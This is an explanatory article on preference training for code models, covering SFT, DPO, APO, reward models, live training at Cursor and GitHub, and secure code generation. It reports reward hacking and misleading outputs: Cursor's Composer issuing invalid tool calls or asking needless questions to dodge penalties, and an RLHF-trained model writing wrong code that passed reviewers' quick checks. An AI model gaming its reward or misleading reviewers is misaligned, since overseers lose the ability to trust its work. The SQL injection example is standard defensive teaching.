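| Correct: problems solved | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
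| Secure: share of programs | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| No smells: problems solved | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| No smells: share of passing programs | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Efficient: problems solved | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Efficient: share of passing programs | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Simple: problems solved | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Simple: share of passing programs | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
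| Concise: problems solved | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Concise: share of passing programs | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The results fit the first half of the rule well. SFT raised the security rate by 13 to 17 percentage points in every model, while DPO alone raised it by 0.6 to 3.5. Adding DPO after SFT changed the rate by less than a percentage point in either direction. SFT also had the best correctness score in all six models, with one tie. DPO alone slightly lowered DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's correctness score, from 8.6% to 8.0%.

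The evidence for the second half of the rule is weaker. On efficiency, four of the six models solved more problems after SFT followed by DPO than after SFT alone, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500. The largest difference favored SFT alone, with which Magicoder 6.7B solved 21.0% of problems, compared with 18.4% after SFT and DPO, a gap of 13 problems. On simplicity, five of the six models solved more problems with SFT alone. Only conciseness fits the rule reasonably well. Four models solved more problems after SFT and DPO than after SFT alone, and for all six, a larger share of the passing programs were concise.

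The shares of passing programs look better for DPO, but this may be partly because each version of a model passes on different problems, some of them easier to solve concisely or quickly. Yin and colleagues therefore also compared the versions only on problems that every version had solved. On those problems, SFT followed by DPO produced the best program most often for the second group of preferences. DPO after SFT seems to make working programs a little faster, simpler or shorter, and sometimes to reduce the number that work.

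The experiment may understate what DPO can do. Training with DPO alone skips the first round of SFT that Rafailov and colleagues recommend for pairs from elsewhere, so the sequence is the fairer test of the method. The pairs also came from people and larger models, which is where Ren and Sutherland expect the squeezing effect to be worst. For security, each pair consisted of a program and a variant with a flaw, and two such similar programs are probably the kind of pair that Razin and colleagues warn about. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether either problem explains the weak security results. (Methods built specifically for security can choose their pairs more carefully.)

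Having a model write its own pairs doesn't reliably fix this. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) had five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters write their own pairs, then applied SFT followed by DPO. They tested both plain pretrained models and versions already trained to follow instructions. The plain version of Llama 3 8B improved from 37% to 53% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The instruction-trained version fell from 61% to 56%, but an AI judge's rating of its code quality rose from 5.4 to 6.5 out of 10. SFT had lowered that rating slightly, so the gain came from DPO. This fits the idea that DPO helps more with quality than with correctness, but the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B showed no such gain, and CodeLlama 7B got worse.

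Yin and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning, which can use test results directly. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared it with DPO on Code Llama 34B, now an old model. On the introductory APPS problems, SFT solved 38.6%, repeated rounds of DPO 34.2%, and reinforcement learning 44.4%. On the harder CodeContests problems, SFT solved 15.2% and reinforcement learning 22.4%, while the DPO model solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments. Reinforcement learning needed careful tuning, as the first configuration solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems. When a program can verify the answer, the more important choice may be between SFT and reinforcement learning, and DPO may matter little.

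### Shifting from SFT to DPO during training

Yin and colleagues wanted to spare trainers the choice between methods, so they combined the two losses into one, which they named Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO):

APO loss = α × DPO loss + (1 − α) × SFT loss

The weight α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an answer. If an answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product would be 0.216 and α would be its cube root, 0.6. The loss would then be 60% DPO and 40% SFT. The idea is that preferred answers are unlikely at first, so SFT dominates and makes them more likely. As α rises, DPO makes up more of the loss.

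The shift from SFT to DPO is probably less clear-cut than that. A 100-token program whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8 gets an α of 0.8, even though the model has only about a two in ten billion chance of writing the whole program. DPO also may not dominate when α is high. With β = 0.1, a DPO step initially pushes the preferred answer up only a twentieth as hard as an SFT step, so SFT would still supply most of the upward push at α = 0.8.

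APO's new element is its changing weight; earlier work had already added an SFT term to DPO. Razin and colleagues tried an SFT term in their refusal experiment and found that removing pairs with very similar answers worked better. In the tracked code examples, APO made preferred programs more likely and quickly made rejected ones less likely. It also gave programs faster than the preferred ones a higher probability than SFT did, which is better evidence of finding improvements than any result from DPO alone.

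The benchmark results are mixed. APO solved fewer problems than SFT in four of the six models and tied in the other two, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it consistently matches or surpasses the existing strategies. For Qwen 7B, APO scored 24.8% and SFT scored 27.0%. APO also solved fewer problems with smell-free code than SFT in all six models, although a larger share of its passing programs were smell-free in five. The two methods were within a point of each other on security.

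For the second group of preferences, Yin and colleagues compared APO with SFT followed by DPO. With APO, five of six models solved more problems on efficiency, four on simplicity and five on conciseness. But SFT alone had been the stronger method on simplicity, where it beat APO in four models and tied in a fifth. Some of the efficiency scores are odd. For example, Magicoder's 21.9% would mean it solved 109.5 of 500 problems, so something about that evaluation must have differed.

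APO's clearest advantage over the two-stage sequence is its shorter training time, which was 219 minutes instead of 344 when training for correctness. SFT alone took 122 minutes and about three quarters of the memory, so a trainer who mainly wants working code has little reason in these results to prefer APO to SFT.

### Who chose the better program?

Fixed rules and software tools, rather than people, determined which program in each training pair was preferred, although Yin and colleagues present these methods as ways to align models with human coding preferences.

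| Preference | Preferred program | Rejected program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | ranks highest on tests, with harder tests counting more | ranks lowest |
| Security | has no injected flaw | has an injected flaw |
| Code smells | passes the style checker Pylint | has a problem that Pylint flags |
| Efficiency | uses the fewest processor instructions | uses the most |
| Complexity | has the fewest independent paths | has the most |
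| Conciseness | has the fewest tokens | has the most |

Automatic labels are easy to produce and consistent. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) also labels a program that passes its tests as better than one that fails, as do Sivapiran and Uddin. For correctness, this is hard to object to, since almost every developer would make the same choice if the tests are good.

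A rule about code style can conflict with a preference. Sivapiran and Uddin illustrate readability with two versions of a function that finds the longest common beginning of several strings. Both use the same method, but one has descriptive names and generous spacing, while the other has one-letter names and crowded lines. Sivapiran and Uddin label the second version unreadable, but the conciseness rule would mark it as preferred because it is shorter.

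The complexity measure may have a more serious flaw. It counts the independent paths through a program, and every program has at least one. Yet the preferred programs in the training data averaged 0.55, so many must have scored zero. This is probably because Radon, the tool that did the counting, scores only functions and classes. A script that defines neither would then count as perfectly simple. If so, Qwen 7B's jump from 30% to 96% on simplicity may be partly because it stopped organising its code into functions.

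Yin and colleagues checked their complexity and conciseness measures against human judgment after training. Ten professional engineers compared 702 programs from the trained models with the solutions supplied by APPS. They agreed with the automatic measure 94.6% of the time on complexity and 96.0% on conciseness. These figures make the measures look slightly more reliable than they are, because both the engineers and the measures rated the model's program as better in nearly nine cases out of ten. Judges who guessed in the same proportions would have agreed about 83% of the time on complexity and 76% on conciseness. The actual agreement is well above chance, which suggests that most of the programs really were simpler or shorter.

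The engineers judged whether one program was less complex or more concise than another, not which one they would rather maintain. The study didn't cover the other four preferences, and it came too late to affect the training pairs. Those pairs also contrasted extremes. For conciseness, the preferred programs averaged 114 tokens and the rejected ones 756. A developer choosing between two reasonable suggestions rarely has such an easy choice. When Yin and colleagues used less extreme pairs for efficiency, complexity and conciseness, the results fell by about 3% on average.

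All six measures also apply to a finished program, regardless of what the user asked for beyond solving the exercise. In the developers' logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint was that an agent had broken an explicit instruction. A model could improve on all six measures without getting better at following such instructions.

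## Where do the judgments come from, and can they be trusted?

Tests and style checkers can check only some of what developers want and ethical norms require. To get judgments on the rest, trainers can pay people to compare programs, train a reward model on choices programmers have already made, or record how programmers respond to suggestions while they work.

### Paying people to compare programs

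Comparing code carefully is slow. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare pairs of Python programs, with three developers on each pair. A developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so each pair took 23.4 person-minutes, which would cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. At that rate, 350,000 pairs would take more than 136,000 hours and cost over $2 million. The cost would be higher with experienced programmers, who rarely work for the minimum wage.

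For most pairs, the researchers already knew which program was better, so they could check the developers' majority verdict. Tests had shown which program was correct, and a count of processor instructions had shown which was faster. Each security pair had one program that a static analyser (a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns) had flagged and a repaired version that it passed. A tie counted as half right. The shares in the middle columns below are calculated from the published scores and tie rates.

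| Quality | Developers' score | Chose the better program | Saw no difference | Chose the worse program | Best AI model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 68.9% |
| Speed | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.8% | 73.9% | 3.3% | 99.5% |

When judging security, the developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program. They usually missed the vulnerability, but when they did choose a program, they were right about 87% of the time. None of them reported low confidence. If trainers discard ties, such comparisons would produce few security labels, most of them correct. If trainers instead ask which program people would rather use, people who see no difference in security will choose for another reason, such as length, and might favour the vulnerable program.

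The AI models, which are now old, were much worse than people at spotting incorrect programs but nearly perfect on security. The security result probably overstates their ability, because a static analyser had picked the vulnerable programs and a judge could do well by recognising the same well-known patterns. A pattern may not reveal that a reset link containing the user's account number is dangerous, because the danger depends on what the rest of the application does with it.

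Liu and colleagues also trained small models as judges, on programmers' changes to their own code and on corrections by a larger model. When the prompt no longer named a quality to judge, accuracy on security fell from 95% to 83% for one model and from 92% to 74% for another. Comments in the code made both models worse at picking the correct program, possibly because a confidently worded comment makes faulty code look right.

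In a separate exercise with no known answer, the developers saw two solutions to each of 309 tasks and chose the one they would use. The researchers had picked the two most different solutions out of eight, but only 145 pairs remained after they removed ties and conflicting votes. As with METR's maintainers, the developers often had no shared preference.

### Can training on approval hide mistakes?

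A reviewer's blind spots matter more in training than in a single review, because training makes whatever the reviewer approves more common, including mistakes the reviewer tends to miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training against a reward model that imitates people's judgments.

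One research team didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it used a substitute. In a pilot study, reviewers judged programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests. The team therefore rewarded a code model with 7 billion parameters for passing the two easiest of the tests for each APPS problem, which had 34 on average. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers. Results on the full set of tests had a weaker correlation with the verdicts (0.49).

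Ten students with Python experience then reviewed programs that the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on tests of their own, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the increase.

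After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first one. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers couldn't easily follow the logic and depended on tests. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the tests instead of two, it solved more problems, and its remaining mistakes misled reviewers far less often.

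In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results. They found the worst problems in a companion experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. With the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

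The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem statements and limited answers to 384 tokens. The answer limit may have favoured dense programs, which are harder to review, regardless of human approval. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment or any of the human reviews. In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that such cut-offs are common in popular training software.

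The programming model was not trained on human approval, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. A reward that checks no more than a quick review would can apparently produce wrong programs that pass a quick review, though someone should repeat the test with complete problem statements. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, but they distinguish feedback from hired annotators from feedback from users. They think Wen's experiment reveals little about annotator feedback, and they say user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

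### Learning a judge from merged code

A reward model is much cheaper to run than a panel of developers, but it still has to learn from people's choices, and public code contains many of them. When a programmer revises a file and the maintainer merges the change, both have in effect judged the new version better.

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, turned such changes into preference pairs for five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They worked in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby). Suppose a programmer once replaced the account number in a reset link with a random code. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

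1. A search of GitHub's public archives finds the change, because it touches a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. A small classifier for each criterion looks for relevant changes. The researchers trained it on examples found with search terms such as "memory leak" or "session hijacking", and the one for security picks this change out.
3. The change stays in the collection if it was part of a merged pull request, nobody later reverted it, and the project has some standing (at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues).
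4. Several language models compare the two versions and check that the change improves security and does little else.
5. A language model writes a request that either version could plausibly answer. The new version becomes the preferred answer and the old one the rejected answer.

This produced 126,586 pairs, a little over a third of the collection's more than 350,000. Most of the other pairs don't record a programmer's choice between two versions. About 77,000 contrast a relevant result from a code-search dataset with a near miss, 55,000 contrast a working program with a copy into which a model inserted a bug, and 38,000 contain artificial security fixes. Many of the rest come from programming contests, with measurements showing which program was correct, ran faster or used less memory.

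Even for the mined pairs, the human judgment is indirect. The programmer never saw the request that the language model wrote, and language models determined what the change was for. All the code changes used for training date from before March 2019, so the pairs can't reflect libraries or security advice that came later.

The researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, first on about 110,000 general preferences and then on the code pairs. They used the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section and added two terms, one to preserve the model's ability to predict the preferred program and one to discourage extreme scores. In most examples, the prompt named the one criterion to judge. The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs. A model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred program higher, so random guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

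| Criterion | Athene-RM-70B, the best earlier model overall | Themis 32B | Themis 8B | Themis 8B trained only on this criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.7% | 94.3% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Speed | 67.1% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| Memory use | 77.2% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| Readability | 75.5% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 71.1% |
| Security | 78.3% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 87.3% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for qualities other than correctness. That is fair for many of the models they tested but too harsh on the best ones, which scored well above chance. The comparison also favours Themis, because it was trained on this kind of question and most of the other models weren't. By the researchers' own counts, about three quarters of the benchmark's security pairs and nine tenths of its readability pairs came from the same mining procedure as the training data.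 Those pairs came from different projects and later dates, so the models hadn't memorised the answers.

The last two columns show that a model trained on all five criteria beat each specialist on the specialist's own criterion, by 15 points for readability. This was not guaranteed, because training on several criteria at once could have made the model worse at each, for instance by teaching it to prefer short programs for one purpose and long ones for another. The improvement may be because some of what makes code correct or secure also helps in judging whether it is readable, or because the extra pairs gave the model more practice. Specialists did less well on other criteria. The one trained only on correctness scored 76% on security but 59% on speed.

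Naming a single criterion in the prompt helped a little. The 8B model averaged 89.8% with one quality named, 88.2% with all of them listed, and 87.9% in a version that had never received such prompts. Merging five separately trained specialists into one model yielded only 77.1%, probably because each had learned its own scoring scale.

One model can judge all the criteria with very little interference between them, but the benchmark hardly addresses what a trainer should do when they conflict. The procedure kept changes that improved one quality without creating other problems, so it tended to filter out changes that made a program faster but harder to read. A reward model can score speed and readability separately, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them against each other, and developers will disagree.

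Paul and colleagues indirectly tested what might happen when a code model trains against these scores, by giving the reward models pairs altered with tricks known to fool AI judges. The 32B model still chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, while the 0.6B model was close to guessing. Reinforcement learning would make any trick that raises the score more common, so the large models are much safer choices than the small ones, even though the small ones do fairly well on ordinary pairs. But even a judge that fails on nearly one altered pair in five could do real damage over a long training run.

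### Rewards from the editor

Programmers who use an AI editor judge code as part of their normal work, without being paid for the judgments. Cursor's completion model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to these suggestions.

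The difficulty is knowing when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

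0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

With a 40% chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average, which is better than silence. With a 10% chance it loses 0.15, so silence is better. Training for the highest average reward therefore teaches the model to make suggestions only above the threshold, without anyone having to build a separate predictor of acceptance. The numbers also express a view of how annoying a bad suggestion is, since one acceptance makes up for three rejections. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% would use 0.6 and −0.4. (The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance of making more suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

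The method requires responses to the current version of the model, because a rejection of an old version's output is weak evidence of what the new one should change. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses and trains again. Collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours after each release.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefited by having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, which is useful but a more modest improvement than the model writing better code.

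GitHub's figures for next edit suggestions, a similar Copilot feature, show the same pattern in May and November but not in April, when the feature made more suggestions and programmers accepted more of them. Each row below compares a new release with the one it replaced, and the last column multiplies the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Implied number accepted |
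|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | no change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May release was a response to developers who said the feature made too many suggestions. Others wanted more, and GitHub concluded that developers have no universal preference about the number of suggestions.

GitHub first trained the feature on its own pull requests, and the result was worse than an untuned model. The trained model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. A pull request contains the finished change but not the half-written lines, abandoned attempts and pauses that came before it. So although merged code works well enough for Themis as a record of which finished version is better, it is a poor guide to when a programmer wants help. GitHub replaced the pull requests with recordings of volunteers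 editing code, and later added reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge.

### How the rewards misfired

Cursor has extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it. The model twice learned to raise its reward in ways that made it less useful.

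An agent has to issue a tool call in a set format to read a file or run a command. When training its Composer model, Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so these attempts never received a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other problem was that Composer began to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it couldn't lose reward for a bad edit if it asked a question instead. Some of its questions may have been good ones, since agents often guess wrongly when a request leaves something out. But the reward included no incentive to stop asking. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward to stabilise it.

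Both failures come from the same reward calculation that makes Tab work. When an attempt would probably be penalized, a model does better by choosing any action that scores zero. For a completion tool, that action is showing no suggestion, which is what the programmer wants when the guess is poor. An agent that has been asked to do a job shouldn't stay silent, so the safe action turned out to be a broken command or an unnecessary question.

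GitHub's completion model went wrong in the other direction. *The road to better completions* reports that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments. The paper describes the reward only as covering quality, relevance and helpfulness, so it may not have been based on live user behaviour. Live behaviour does help GitHub decide which models to release, and this had also caused a problem. Earlier versions of Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions that are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep.

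The companies report these gains from the newer models:

| Model | Change in users' behaviour | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | edits stay in the code 2.28% more; dissatisfied replies fall 3.13% | delay falls 10.3% |
| GitHub's completion model | accepted and kept characters rise 20%; acceptance rate rises 12% | delay falls 35% |

The companies measured their own products and gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor's figures come from a randomised comparison between versions, which is a sound method, but the effects are small. None of the figures isolates the effect of fixing the reward, because in both cases the new model was also faster. Copilot Arena's users were less likely to accept a suggestion the longer they waited for it, so some of GitHub's gain may be due to speed. GitHub's new model had also gone through other training.

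### What acceptance leaves out

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A model that games a simulated task gets a higher score, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports reward hacking on artificial tasks scored by tests. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempt to cheat in effect gives developers a bug report. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

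The argument holds for broken tool calls and pointless questions, because they leave the user without the edit, but it fails for flaws that the user doesn't notice. Users have little time to notice them, since Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work for longer between messages, which would let users judge a complete result, but they would still be judging it on the day it was written.

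Suppose a completion model can finish the password-reset link in two ways. Programmers accept the version with the account number, which fits on one line, 60% of the time. They accept the version with a random code, which needs a new database column, 50% of the time. Under Tab's simplified reward, the insecure version averages 0.35 and the secure one 0.25, so training makes the insecure version more common, and the reward doesn't change if an attacker finds the link six months later.

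Once someone finds a vulnerability, Cursor could in principle trace it to the suggestion that introduced it and penalise the model. But live training depends on responses to the current version, and with a release every few hours, the version that made the suggestion would be hundreds of releases out of date. Late discoveries fit more naturally into preference pairs, which don't have to come from the model in training. The mined commits in Themis already include some of these discoveries. When a programmer merges a security fix, the rejected version is often code that somebody once accepted, and the preference reflects what people learned about it afterwards. This is probably the best reason to keep using old commits alongside live data, although they include only the flaws that someone found and fixed in public. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it. For code,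 that could mean showing reviewers the result of an automated attack on the page before they choose.

Even with hindsight, the customers whose accounts the link exposes have no say in the judgment. GitHub is exploring suggestions that adapt to each developer's habits, which seems right for matters of taste such as how often to interrupt. If those habits also shaped what the code does, developers who regularly accept insecure code would get more of it. To include the customers' interests, a trainer has to add a judge that checks for the harm, such as a security specialist or a reward model used specifically to assess security, and give its judgment enough weight to overrule a popular suggestion.

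## Can training make generated code secure?

Training can reduce the number of vulnerabilities a code model writes, but the improvement is usually much smaller when researchers count only programs that also work. When six agents had to write code for parts of real projects that had once contained a vulnerability, the best agent produced code that was both working and secure only a quarter of the time.

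### How often is the code vulnerable?

That figure comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of increasing size: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a section of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. One set of hidden tests checks that the program works, and another attacks it while it runs.

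The agents completed 74% to 91% of the tasks, but their code both worked and withstood the attacks on only 16% to 25% of all tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best, followed closely by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89% of tasks but was also secure on only 25%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

These rates don't describe ordinary code, because every task is set at the site of a known vulnerability and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was used to help write the test and was then evaluated on it, ranking in the middle of the models tested.

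Shorter tasks give milder results. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write 100 programs for each of 119 small functions in CWEval, a benchmark that also tests both whether code works and whether it is secure. Among the newest flagship models of seven developers, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every developer's newest flagship wrote more working, secure code than its earliest one in the study, so general progress helps, but unevenly. Almost every model still copies a user's line breaks into log files, which lets an attacker forge entries. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek are also more likely than earlier ones to treat a user's search text as a pattern, which lets an attacker write one that ties up the computer.

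How often agents write secure code depends heavily on the kind of flaw they must avoid. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the agents' code was working and secure in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a simple check that an index is within bounds. The figure was below 1% where the danger was revealing information to the wrong person, as the password-reset page does when it tells strangers who has an account. The researchers' explanation is that careful programmers write bounds checks anyway, while deciding what to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program.

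Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the insecure code, because asking for secure code helps. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of working, secure solutions rose from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for two others, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. So some models can write secure code much more often than they do by default, and training on preferences ought to be able to close that gap.

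User complaints are unlikely to close the gap between working code and secure code. In one of the benchmark's tasks, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they uncovered, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it had chosen a file reader that lets attackers create program objects of their choice through an uploaded file. Someone importing ordinary files would see the feature work and accept it, so a reward based on acceptance would favour the insecure code.

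### Two queries that differ by a few tokens

Suppose a function looks up a customer by name. A preference pair might contain these two lines, with the first rejected and the second preferred:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

For a customer called Alice, both lines return Alice's record. But if a visitor attempts SQL injection by typing `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the first line joins it into the query, making the condition true for every customer in the table. The second line sends the name separately as a parameter, so the database looks for a customer with that exact name and finds none.

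If the function is 100 tokens long, the two versions may differ in only ten or so. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the secure version therefore mostly trains the model on tokens that have nothing to do with security. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the two versions, and everything before the first difference cancels. Later tokens don't cancel, even when they are identical, because a token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. DPO therefore also trains the model on harmless later lines. Razin and colleagues found that DPO tends to make the preferred answer less likely when the two answers are nearly identical, as they are here.

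*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) proposes Localized Preference Optimization (LPO) for such pairs. A program compares the two versions and marks the tokens that differ. The preference part of the loss counts only the marked tokens, while ordinary SFT on the rest of the secure version keeps the model in practice at writing working code:

LPO loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α × U, where Δ = β × (S⁺/n⁺ − S⁻/n⁻)

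S⁺ and S⁻ are the summed log-probabilities of the marked tokens in the secure and insecure versions, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of those versions. U is the log-probability of the secure version's unmarked tokens, and γ is the margin by which the secure version must lead. Unlike DPO, the method uses no reference model. The researchers set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

Suppose both versions have 100 tokens and the model is still more likely to join strings, with S⁺ = −6 and S⁻ = −2. Then Δ is 10 × (−0.06 + 0.02) = −0.4, and the preference part of the loss is −log σ(−5.8), or about 5.8. For Δ to reach the margin, S⁺ would have to exceed S⁻ by 54, which would make the insecure tokens more than 10²³ times less likely than the secure ones. Under this formula, then, the push toward the secure version hardly weakens during training when a small difference sits in a long program. This may be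 why the SFT part is so important.

The training data were about 10,000 pairs of Python programs written by GPT-4o, each with an explanation of the flaw and the fix. The models learned to write the explanation before the code. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, found problems in 37% of the programs meant to be secure. The researchers had GPT-4o revise them once, after which 13% still had problems. The table shows results for four small models, first on security-sensitive requests and then on ordinary programming exercises.

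| Model | Insecure: before | SFT | LPO | Exercises solved: before | SFT | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 42.8% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 32.5% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

LPO cut the insecure share well below what SFT achieved. DPO on the same pairs barely differed from SFT (31.8% for StarCoder2), and Yin and colleagues also found that DPO did little for security. The researchers report that LPO also improves general coding. This is true relative to the untrained models, but SFT produced most of that improvement, and LPO reversed some of it. On a second set of exercises, three of the models did slightly better with LPO than with SFT, while Mistral fell from 37.1% to 28.7%.

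When the researchers removed the SFT term, the insecure share of StarCoder2's code fell further, to 8.0%, but the model solved 27.4% of the second set of exercises instead of 38.9%. They found that models trained without this term drift towards incoherent code, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure. Without the written explanations, the model solved only 18.8%.

There are two reasons to discount the security figures somewhat. The researchers used CodeQL and Bandit both to help clean the training data and to score the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever these two tools flag. They also measured security and function on different problems, so the results don't show how many programs were both secure and working. An older method called SafeCoder eliminated SQL injection, the flaw in the example above, from StarCoder2's programs, but LPO did not.

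### Secure because it doesn't work

SafeCoder trains a model on real vulnerabilities and the fixes programmers made, raising the probability of the fixed code and lowering that of the vulnerable code. ProSec applies DPO to synthetic pairs of secure and vulnerable code, mixed with ordinary coding examples to preserve the model's other skills. Both date from 2024, and later researchers have retested them several times.

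In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reproduced ProSec and SafeCoder and tested the resulting models on requests chosen to provoke vulnerable code. Both models still produced a lot of it, in about 33% of programs for ProSec and 43% for SafeCoder. Replacing SafeCoder's loss with DPO gave 45%. The comparison includes no figure for a model without security training, so it doesn't show how many flaws either method removed. Some of the researchers had also built ProSec, the method that did better.

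Even these rates don't account for whether the programs worked. A lookup function that returns nothing has no injection flaw, so a detector will pass it. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 54.6% of SafeCoder's programs as secure, but only 10.2% both worked and passed every analyser. Across the methods tested, 37% to 60% of outputs didn't work, and these were disproportionately likely to be rated secure.

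In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found the same pattern across a much larger set of techniques, including training, prompting and repair. The security techniques reduced detector warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

### A reward that empty code can't win

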